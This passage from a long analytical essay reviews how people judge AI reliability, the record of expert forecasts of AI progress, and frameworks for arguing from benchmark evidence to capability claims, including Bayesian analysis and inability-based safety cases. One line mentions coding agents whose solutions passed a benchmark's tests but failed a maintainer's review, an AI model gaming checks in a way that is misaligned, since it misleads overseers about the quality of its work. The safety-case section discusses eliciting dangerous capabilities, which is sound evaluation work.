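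A more recent experiment seems to conflict with theirs. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for a success. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on simple diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on complex ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more.

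The two results may be compatible, because Dreyfuss and Raux showed people one answer and Anthis and colleagues showed them ten. In the example of the students, one success and one failure leave the observer at 37.5%, whether the student failed the easy question or the hard one. When all the questions separate strong from weak students equally well, only the number of correct answers matters. Someone who applied the human model perfectly could therefore have bid the same whichever diagrams the tool got wrong. The experiment also can't rule out a difference of two or three cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered the bids.

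### Whether models succeed where people expect

A model that is better than another on every question can still do worse in use if its answers give people a wrong idea of what it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its user learns to give it only arithmetic, so she gets no wrong answers. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Its user may see it solve a multivariable problem and then give it all her mathematics questions. If those are split equally among arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

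To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. They changed them more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

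Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT to predict people's reactions and used its predictions in place of people's beliefs to compare eight language models. A model scores well if people are confident about the questions it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for a user who relies on a model whenever she is at least 50% confident in it, but the worst (0.379) for a user who needs 99% confidence.

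The differences at 99% are small, since the best score was 0.392, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At that threshold, the scoring rule gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one and divides by the total weight, so the score is close to the average doubt people feel about questions the model gets wrong. Being wrong less often barely improves a model's score. The result suggests that GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to anticipate than those of weaker models, but it doesn't show that cautious users would have met more errors with GPT-4.

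### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

Both of these 2024 studies used models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and both measured people's reactions to a single answer. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people through 30 decisions each with a simulated AI. Ten decisions concerned grammar, ten travel planning and ten questions about images, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy separately for each kind of task. After every decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

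People who finished one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more. Biswas and colleagues expected rational users to start each task afresh. That seems too strict for real systems. Zhu found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so success at grammar is some evidence about travel planning. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people still expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated after seeing that they weren't, which is a problem because they were ignoring evidence.

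Biswas and colleagues also compared people's learning within each task with a standard rule. If someone starts with belief p₀ and holds it as firmly as if she had already seen S cases, then after c successes and f failures her belief should be

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

If the starting belief is 70% and S is 10, one failure should lower the belief to about 64%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the rule requires.

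*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses the same data and shows that this average describes few of the individual responses. In 67.3% of cases the reported belief didn't change. When it did change, it followed the rule closely, with a slope of 0.949 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some people may have changed their minds slightly but given the same round number, so an unchanged report doesn't prove that someone ignored the evidence.

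People's general impressions of an AI also affect how they judge it on single cases. *Believing vs. Achieving* (Spitzer and Holstein, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which 240 people decided case by case whether to let an AI judge if someone earned more than $50,000. Their initial opinion of the AI continued to influence how they rated it on each case. They also rated it more highly on particular cases than in general, though information about its performance removed that optimism.

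### The record of expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting things like political events. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the survey of November and December 2025. In one question, respondents predicted the best score that any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

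After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the question counts the best result from any model, which makes a high score by luck more likely. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

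The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a similar miss. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. With more than seven months of the forecast period left, that result already exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two.

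The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, roughly as many as they expected in the last eight months of 2026, yet they allowed at least three years for it. Either many of them expected progress to slow sharply or they answered the two questions without comparing them. (Medians of separate questions also needn't describe any one person's view.)

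An earlier tournament had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists questions about long-term risks, as well as 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But participants underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, says this was especially true of superforecasters.

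In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His own forecast, which assumed existing trends would continue, was too low.

Most of these underestimates come from the same few years, when AI improved faster than people expected, so they are closer to one large error than to dozens of independent ones. A panel that raised all its forecasts to correct for them would overshoot if progress slowed.

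A panel's median forecast leaves out much of what its members believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, for example, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

AI may soon make such forecasts itself. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that early in 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score there by 2028. That forecast may still prove right, since the institute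 announced only that AI had probably drawn level. It's also unclear how good AI is at conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government restricted a system. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

### Extrapolating from trends and smaller models

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra forecast when AGI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train, using comparisons such as the human brain, and projecting the growth in available computation. Her estimate was around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, argues that most of her premises held up but that her date now looks about twenty years too late, which nobody can confirm until AGI arrives.

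A date calculated this way depends heavily on its inputs. If AGI needs a million times more computation than is available now, and the supply doubles every year, AGI is 20 years away. If the supply triples every year, AGI is less than 13 years away. If the supply doubles every year but AGI needs a billion times more computation, AGI is 30 years away.

Developers have a smaller version of this problem before an expensive training run, when they want to know how good the new model will be. They can train a series of small models and extrapolate. The easiest thing to extrapolate is the training loss, which is the average of −log p over a large amount of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The loss often follows a curve of roughly this form:

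loss = E + A / C^b

Here C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove, and A and b are constants. If the removable part is 0.8 with one unit of computation and 0.4 with 100 units, the curve predicts 0.2 with 10,000.

The loss is easier to predict than a task score because it averages over a vast number of fragments, so chance errors mostly cancel, and because any small rise in the probability the model gives to the correct fragment lowers it. A benchmark may have only a few hundred questions, and a small improvement often doesn't change whether an answer is right. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose training raises the probability of the right option from 2% to 4%, which lowers the loss on that answer. If it also raises the probability of a wrong option from 1% to 5%, a model that used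 to choose the right option now chooses the wrong one.

The choice of metric can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten parts and is marked correct only if every part is right, and that errors are independent. A model that gets each part right 60% of the time will pass 0.6% of the questions, while one at 80% will pass 11% and one at 95% will pass 60%. The weakest of these models would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so a developer who looked only at the scores of small models might see no progress, even though the share of correct parts was rising. The jump is still real for users who need the whole answer to be right, as they do with a telephone number.

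Even a perfect forecast of training loss would not be enough to predict what a model can do. Astra got two different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the same parameters, and therefore the same training loss. Extrapolation is most likely to work when a new model is similar to earlier ones. It can be badly wrong when developers change how they train models, as the forecasts from transcripts were for mathematics when reasoning models appeared.

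### Predictable AI

A user can't tell from a forecast of an average score whether the system will succeed at her particular task. Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that evaluation should aim to predict this, and that being able to predict it should take priority over raising performance.

Six hypothetical self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as the road becomes more winding, and another as the fog thickens. The performance of two others depends on both conditions in a fairly simple way, and no simple rule describes when the last two fail. A passenger who knows her route and the weather can tell when to use any of the first four, but using either of the other two is a risk on every journey.

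Their measure of unpredictability is the smallest average error that any available predictor could achieve:

Q = min over p̂ in F of the average of S(p̂(i, s, u), v)

Here the predictor p̂ gives the probability that system s will succeed at task i for user u. The actual result is v, and S is a penalty for inaccurate forecasts, such as the squared error. F is the set of predictors that someone has the resources to train and use.

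Two systems can each succeed at 80% of tasks but differ in how predictable their failures are. If one fails at random, the best possible forecast is 80% for every task, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. If the other fails on every document that contains a table and no others, anyone who knows this can forecast every result with zero error. They can also handle those documents themselves and give the system only work that it will do correctly.

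Unpredictability depends on who is predicting as well as on the system. ChatGPT's results were very unpredictable for the people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, but a trained predictor might have found a pattern in them. The predictors that used 18 ratings of each question's demands are an example of what Zhou, Casares and colleagues want. Any predictor that learns from past results relies on new tasks and new versions of the system resembling the old ones.

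Predictability isn't very useful by itself. Zhou, Casares and colleagues point out that a system that sends every customer complaint to the wrong department is perfectly predictable. (They also give a system that picks one of five departments at random a predictability of 20%, but by their own definition it should be 80%, because someone who always predicted failure would be right four times in five.) Whether predictability should come before performance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For first drafts that an editor will check anyway, a system that is right 99% of the time and fails at random is better than one that is right 80% of the time and fails in known cases. For driving, the second may be safer, if someone else drives in the known cases.

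### When an opinion adds to the evidence

If an expert's opinion about what a system can do is based only on published test results, it gives no further warrant to someone who already knows those results and how to interpret them. Treating it as extra evidence would count the results twice. Her opinion is still useful to people who can't interpret the results themselves. It gives everyone further warrant if she has also seen unpublished results or tried the system on many problems in her own field.

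Asking more experts helps less than it might seem to, because they read the same reports and tend to make the same mistakes. If n forecasts each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If individual forecasts are typically off by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 300 of them reduces the typical error only to about 7 points. The experts repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress, which suggests that their errors are correlated.

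Experience with a system does little to improve people's judgements of it unless they find out when they are wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial still believed that AI had made them faster after it had slowed them down. Company leaders have evidence that others lack because they see unreleased models, but they also benefit from optimism. In Todd's comparison, what they said would happen in six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. That record supports taking their short-term claims seriously but expecting some delay.

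When a system already exists, a test on the task itself is usually better evidence than anyone's opinion. The lawyer can give it ten old contracts and compare its drafts with the ones she used. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist, so a forecast about one needs support from the forecaster's record on similar questions. Expert panels have started to build such a record for benchmark scores a year or two ahead. They have none for the arrival of AGI, which the institute's median expert puts at 2050 if it comes before 2100. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel has underestimated short-term benchmark scores, but this is only a weak reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, because it may not also be overestimating how hard the rest of those jobs will be for AI.

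## Frameworks for arguing from evidence to a capability claim

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a language model can reason well enough to check its loan contracts for mistakes. The model has scored 85% on a reasoning benchmark, another bank reports a successful trial, and an expert is optimistic. The bank still needs an argument from this evidence to a conclusion about its own contracts. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several frameworks for such arguments, based on different ideas of what a capability claim is about.

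### Validity as a property of a claim

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) explains that, in the psychologist Samuel Messick's theory of validity, researchers validate the inferences people draw from a test score, not the test itself. Michael Kane later refined this approach, which is called argument-based validity.

The tester first states what she wants to conclude from the score and what someone will do with the conclusion. She then writes out the steps that lead there, finds the assumption behind each step, and looks for evidence about the assumptions most likely to be wrong. The bank's argument might have four steps:

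1. The model answered 85% of the benchmark's questions correctly. This assumes that the marking was right.
2. It would do about as well on other questions of the same kind. This assumes that the questions were a fair sample and that the model hadn't seen them before.
3. It would be good at finding mistakes in loan contracts. This assumes that the contracts require the same abilities as the questions, and no others that the model lacks.
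4. The bank can stop having a lawyer read every contract. This assumes that the model would miss few enough mistakes for the bank to bear the cost.

Each kind of assumption has failed in practice. The first step fails when a benchmark rejects correct answers, as SWE-bench Verified did, and the second fails when there is contamination. The third step failed for coding agents whose solutions passed a benchmark's tests but did not pass a software maintainer's review. The other bank's trial may support the third step better than the benchmark does, if its contracts are similar.

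The framework works best when someone has a definite use in mind, because the same score can support one use and not another. If the bank only wants the model to flag possible mistakes before a lawyer reads everything, the fourth step is much easier to defend.

Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a score as part of its validity. Critics, including the psychologist Denny Borsboom, object that this makes validity too broad. How fairly the bank treats its lawyers affects whether it should use the model, but not whether the model can find mistakes.

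Freiesleben (2026) raises a different objection in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. He argues that the framework gives testers little help in working out what they are measuring. The bank can test the model on old contracts without deciding what reasoning is. But a developer who announces that a model "can reason" has no such task to check the claim against, and writing out the steps of an argument won't define the word.

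Kane accepted part of this. He distinguished observable attributes, such as how often someone finds mistakes in contracts, from theoretical constructs, such as reasoning, and held that inferences about constructs usually need a theory of how those constructs relate to other things. Defenders of the framework can therefore reply that it covers how a score is used, while another theory explains what the score means. Freiesleben reports this reply and expects his own approach to benefit from Kane's once researchers understand the capabilities better. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to start with the score's use or its meaning. The objection is weak in the case of the bank, which can name its task.

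A developer can write down a definition of a capability before choosing a test for it. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) separate four levels: a loose background concept, a precise "systematized" version of it, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. For example, "reasoning" might be systematized as "drawing conclusions that follow from stated premises in several steps". The instrument could then be a benchmark of logic problems, and the measurements would be the marked answers. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. A written definition may still be a bad one, but critics can then identify what is wrong with it.

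Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rigor in AI* that correct calculations can't make up for a badly chosen construct. They list six kinds of rigor, including conceptual rigor (clear and well-justified constructs), methodological rigor (of which correct calculations are only a part) and interpretative rigor (inferences that the findings support).

Other tools, such as Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card, help readers find the assumptions without judging them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) also does this, by mapping the parts of an evaluation from the choice of task to the analysis of results. Carro and colleagues call the map descriptive rather than normative, so it shows the bank what to look for in a report but not whether the report's conclusion follows.

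### Capability terms defined by their relations

In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct such as reasoning gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of lawlike relations to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. Someone would already know much of what "reasoning" means if they knew that it helps people solve logic puzzles, tends to go with a good working memory, and differs from knowing many facts.

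Freiesleben recommends choosing a network before building a benchmark. He would start with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, such as reasoning and long-term retrieval, are in the middle, and each is a weighted combination of tasks. A general factor at the top explains why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Researchers write tests for the narrow tasks because a single test of "reasoning" would probably miss parts of it. They then check whether the scores are related as the network predicts.

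A simple version of such a network makes numerical predictions. Suppose that every test has a correlation of 0.8 with the capability it measures, that every capability has a correlation of 0.7 with the general factor, and that nothing else connects them. The expected correlations between tests are then

two reasoning tests: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

a reasoning test and a memory test: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31

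If the second correlation turns out to be 0.60, something in the network is wrong. Reasoning and memory may be almost the same ability in these models, with a correlation of 0.60 / 0.64 ≈ 0.94, or the tests may share something else, such as a multiple-choice format. Desai and colleagues faced this kind of choice when their reasoning and knowledge benchmarks ranked models similarly. A network can reveal such a conflict, but researchers have to decide which part of the network to revise.

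The approach suits language models in one respect, because researchers can easily give the same model dozens of tests, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to take that many. *CogBattery* (2026) gives models tasks from research on working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory and other areas, compares the results with those of people in the original studies, and analyses the correlations between tasks. It groups tasks by where they came from, so researchers need the correlations to tell whether the tasks in a group measure the same ability in a model.

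Borsboom thinks relations like these aren't enough. On his causal account, a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. He also doubts that a network can pick out one ability, because several might fit the same place in it. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks may have been too sparse. He finds the causal account too demanding for language models, since researchers have mostly found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition, not for reasoning as a whole.

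Borsboom's worry is somewhat justified here because correlations across models may be weak evidence about any one of them. Scores can correlate just because newer models are better at most things. A single model could also pass the reasoning tests by using a shortcut without noticeably changing the correlations for the whole group. The bank is buying one model, so it would need evidence about that model.

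It is also unclear whether a theory of human abilities applies to machines. Freiesleben concedes that reasoning may relate differently to a language model's other abilities than to a person's. He would still begin with the network of human abilities, because people who hear that a model can reason will expect from it what they would expect from a person. If the two networks differ, developers could use "reasoning" in a sense that is accurate for machines but misleads most of their customers.

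### Weighing rival explanations of a result

A different approach starts with a single system and compares the processes that might have produced its answers. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation*, the abstract of a talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets out the idea. The speaker was probably Raphaël Millière, an Oxford philosopher invited to speak at the conference's workshop *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *MQ Philosophy WIP*, announced a seminar in which he would present a very similar framework, developed with Jennifer Hu.

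Let D be the test results and H a hypothesis about how the system produces its answers. Auxiliary factors are influences on performance that aren't part of the ability, such as the format of the prompt, and a stands for one possible state of those factors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after the test is

P(H | D) = P(H) × L(H) / Σₕ P(h) × L(h)

where L(h) = Σₐ P(a | h) × P(D | h, a)

L(h) is the probability of the results if hypothesis h is true. The tester doesn't know the state of the auxiliary factors, so she calculates the probability of the results in each state and averages them, weighted by how likely each state is. The denominator adds up the same product for every hypothesis she is considering.

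Suppose there are two hypotheses, a general procedure and a shortcut, and the tester gives each a probability of 0.5. Leave the auxiliary factors aside for now. If the general procedure would pass a test with probability 0.9 and the shortcut with probability 0.8, a pass raises the probability of the general procedure only to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

How strongly a passed test supports a capability claim depends on how likely a system would be to pass by using a shortcut instead. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely before testing, and a system with the capability would pass 90% of the time. If a system using the shortcut would pass a first test 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system has the capability from 0.50 to about 0.53. If the shortcut would pass a second test only 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 0.90. The ratio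 of the two chances of passing, known as the Bayes factor, is 1.125 for the first test and 9 for the second.

This can also help a tester choose her next experiment. Before either test, she has one bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. The first test would remove about 0.014 bits on average and the second about 0.53, so she can expect to learn far more from one run of the second, even if the first is a famous benchmark.

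The same test result can be stronger evidence of a capability in one subject than in another. In the test that asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved, a child who doesn't understand other people's beliefs might pass 30% of the time, while a language model that lacks this understanding might pass 80% of the time because it has read many versions of the story. If a child or a model that has the understanding would pass 90% of the time, and the tester again starts with a probability of 0.5, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.75 for the child but only to 0.53 for the model.

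Auxiliary factors, such as the prompt's format, also affect these probabilities. Suppose a model with the general procedure passes the better test 90% of the time if the format suits it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If the tester thinks the two cases are equally likely, the model's overall chance of passing is 55%. The shortcut still passes 10% of the time in either format. After a pass, the probability of the general procedure is 0.85, not much below the earlier 0.90. After a failure it is 0.33, compared with 0.10 if the format were known to be suitable. A second failure in the same format would lower it only to 0.29, because if the model has the general procedure, the format probably caused both failures. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failures always show a lack of competence.

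These probabilities are hard to estimate. The tester may not know how often a shortcut would pass, and she may not have thought of the shortcut the system actually uses. Suppose she moves 0.1 of the probability from the known shortcut to some method nobody has thought of, which would pass the better test as often as the general procedure does. A pass then raises the probability of the general procedure to 0.78 instead of 0.90. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) reduces the guesswork somewhat by working from the demands of each task and one system's own results, without needing scores from other systems. But researchers still have to specify which demands matter.

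### Whether evidence from inside a model counts for more

The ICML abstract also claims that mechanistic evidence, which comes from studying a model's internal computation, can decide between explanations of how the model solves a problem when behaviour can't. Human behaviour can be strong evidence of how a person solves a problem, because decades of research have narrowed down the possible ways and psychologists know a lot about how attention, motivation and memory limits affect performance. Researchers know much less about language models on both counts, so a model's behaviour often fits several explanations equally well.

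*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' choices with known patterns in people's choices, and warns that similar choices don't show that the same mechanism produced them. Mechanistic evidence is probably necessary to tell whether the mechanism is the same.

But evidence from inside a model goes into the same formula as any other evidence, and it tells us little if the rival explanations make it about equally likely. Suppose a probe detects information about carrying in 95% of networks that use it to add, and in 80% of networks that contain it but add by some other method. The Bayes factor is then about 1.2, far below the 9 of the better behavioural test. Swapping the carry information between two sums is more informative. If the answer changes by exactly ten in 80% of networks that use the information and in 2% of those that don't, the Bayes factor is 40.

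In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers often need evidence from a model's behaviour to interpret what they find inside it. In work on a model trained to play the board game Othello, probes gave very different results when researchers described the game in terms of "my turn" and "your turn" instead of black and white. In other work, a probe for whether a model represents a statement as true worked on ordinary statements but failed on negated ones, although later probes did better.

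Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the case, without believing it. Belief and acceptance could contain the same information and guide action in the same way, so a probe might not distinguish them. To tell them apart, a researcher would change the evidence or the practical stakes and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede write about beliefs, desires and intentions, but a similar problem arises with abilities. A component that seems to carry digits might do so only for sums in a certain format, and a researcher would have to vary the format to find out.

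Mechanistic evidence is also hard to get. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that interventions provide the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition, but finds very little such evidence. The best examples for models on their own are narrow, such as work on how a model represents a game board, and such evidence is mostly absent for agents.

The ICML claim is best read as a claim about which procedure a model uses. Mechanistic evidence is likely to count for more when rival procedures would give the same answers on every available test and an experimenter can intervene on the model. When the claim is about success on a particular job, behaviour on that job is more direct evidence, so the bank would learn more from testing the model on a thousand of its own contracts than from a diagram of how the model handles ten words of legal English.

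### Safety cases that argue from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI system is that it isn't able to cause the harm in question. Suppose a developer wants to release a model and claims that it won't enable an amateur to shut down a hospital's computer network. The developer could divide this claim into five:

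1. The developer has listed every route by which an amateur could do this with the model's help.
2. Each route contains a step that the amateur can't do without help.
3. A model that could help enough with that step would pass the developer's test.
4. The model fails the test, even when testers try at least as hard as an attacker would to bring out its abilities.
5. None of this will change before the next round of testing.

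If all five are true, the original claim is true for the period they cover. Only the fourth is mainly about a test result, and even for that one the testers have to judge how hard an attacker would try and how many tokens the attacker could afford.

The third claim links the test to real-world tasks, and it reverses the usual requirement for a test. A test must be at least as hard as the real task for a pass to show that a model can do the task, but no harder than the task for a failure to show that it can't. For example, a model that fails to break into an obscure system might still be able to help someone break into the common one that a hospital uses.

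The third claim is also about the amateur and the model together. A model that can't complete the step alone may still explain it well enough for a person to complete it. Tests of the model alone would miss this, so a developer may also need a trial with people. The results of such a trial can be too imprecise to settle the matter, as they were in the trial with novices in a biology laboratory.

Experts usually have to supply the first two claims from their knowledge of past attacks, and no test of the model will reveal a route they left out. The fifth claim is a forecast. A safety margin like the one METR proposed can make it more plausible, but someone has to decide how large the margin should be.

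Small doubts about each part add up. If each of the five claims has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because the 5% chances of error might not overlap. If the claims are independent, it is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Even 75% is low assurance against an attack on a hospital. The original claim could still be true if one of the five is false, for instance if the experts overlooked a route that the model can't help with anyway, but the argument would no longer be enough to show it.

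An inability argument is strongest when the model is far from having the ability. If the model fails tests much easier than the real step, even after testers have trained it on good examples, reviewers can accept the third and fourth claims without a refined theory of ability. The argument weakens as models improve. Once a model passes an easy test, the developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe, though passing it doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. The developer then needs harder tests that still satisfy the third claim, or a different kind of argument, such as that safeguards will stop attackers from using the ability.

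### Deriving the test from the claim

These frameworks can all be applied to existing benchmarks, but *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that by then it is often too late, because a popular benchmark changes what people mean by the capability it tests. Developers train models to do well on the benchmark, scores become the accepted sign of progress, and researchers gradually come to treat the capability as whatever the benchmark measures. Kalaitzidis distinguishes this from Goodhart's law, in which a measure drifts away from a fixed target once people aim at the measure, because here the target moves too. If everyone came to use "reasoning" to mean whatever reasoning benchmarks reward, those benchmarks could not show that a high-scoring model had failed to reason.

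His proposed remedy, Epistematics, has four steps. The researcher states the claimed capability, identifies the theory behind the claim, works out what a system and its environment would need if the theory were true, and checks whether the proposed test could distinguish a system that meets those requirements from one that gets the same results more simply.

His worked example is a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for "autonomous learning", in which a system would learn from its own experience without people managing its training. One part of their system learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a third decides when to switch between them. They would compare the number of attempts the system needs to learn a new task with the number people need, and measure how many hours of exposure the system needs to acquire language at a child's level.

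The proposal draws on several theories, including cybernetics, which treats learning as the correction of errors through feedback from the environment. By this definition, a system needs a working feedback loop to learn autonomously. But a system with extensive earlier training might pick up a new task in a few attempts without one, so counting attempts can't show whether a system is learning from feedback or relying on that training. Kalaitzidis derives a better test, which is to interrupt the feedback and see whether learning suffers. He also recommends changing the task and its setting in ways that training couldn't have prepared the system for, since testing on a fixed set of tasks can't reveal whether an ability is limited to them.

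These experiments are useful, but the standard behind them is very strict. Kalaitzidis rejects a test if a system without the required mechanism can pass it. Hardly any test would meet that standard, because such a system will sometimes pass by luck. The Bayesian framework handles this better, since a test can still provide strong evidence even if a system without the mechanism passes it 10% of the time.

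The derivation also depends on how someone reads the theory. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that they took an idea from cybernetics without adopting its whole account of learning. Kalaitzidis says that such disagreements are themselves findings, but two researchers who discover that they mean different things by "learning" still don't know which test to use. He also holds that a system with fixed parameters can't have a real-time feedback loop. That may be true of a model alone, but a harness that returns the result of each action to the model seems to give the combined system one.

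Epistematics applies only to claims about mechanisms, as Kalaitzidis acknowledges, and researchers still have to try out the tests it proposes. He says they should reject the framework if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in new conditions at least as well as those tests do. That comparison would be worth making, because the case for Epistematics so far rests on argument and one worked example.

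### What each framework leaves to judgement

Two of the bank's advisers could agree on all the evidence about the model but disagree about whether to trust the model. The framework they use affects where the disagreement appears and how easily they can resolve it.

In an argument-based analysis, they would probably disagree about whether the benchmark questions are similar enough to contracts, and about how much evidence is enough. Testing the model on old contracts would help with the first question, but the framework doesn't settle the second. With a nomological network, they might agree that a predicted correlation had failed but disagree about whether to blame the tests or the theory of reasoning. That dispute could last years, and the bank has little reason to wait for the answer.

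Two advisers who disagree about a test can use Bayesian analysis to calculate whether their disagreement matters. Suppose one thinks a model using a shortcut would pass the test 10% of the time, and the other thinks 40%. Both start with a probability of 0.5 that the model uses the general procedure, and both think the general procedure would pass 90% of the time. If the model passes, their probabilities rise to 0.90 and 0.69. If the bank they advise requires a probability of at least 0.6, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it requires 0.8, they should look for a better estimate of how often the shortcut would pass, or find a test it fails more often. However, these results can seem more precise than they are if both advisers made up their numbers.

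A safety case depends more on the people who list the routes to harm, who often work for the developer, which wants to release the model. Epistematics depends on whoever chooses the theory behind the capability, and a researcher who dislikes current models could choose a theory whose requirements those models can't meet.

Omissions are harder to deal with than open disagreements. If neither adviser notices an assumption, a shortcut, a route to harm or a shared feature of the tests, they can agree on an argument that only looks complete. The bank could pay an outsider to look for what they missed. It could also have lawyers keep reading a random sample of the contracts after the model takes over, which may expose mistakes that nobody predicted.

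## Why sound studies may not add up to one conclusion

A bank that wants to trust a model with its loan contracts will rarely find one study that covers everything it needs to know. It may have a benchmark score from the developer and another firm's study of how often lawyers catch an AI system's mistakes. Even if both studies are sound, combining them may tell the bank nothing about its own contracts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, states the problem as a principle about warrant:

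Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not together imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

When one inference starts from the conclusion of another, evidence can justify each inference separately without justifying the chain.

### Where two studies have to match

Reynolds illustrates this with legal research. In one study, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the texts needed to answer them. In another, an application searches a legal database and drafts memos, and the lawyers who review the drafts catch 99% of the invented citations. Together, these results do not establish that reviewed memos will nearly always be right.

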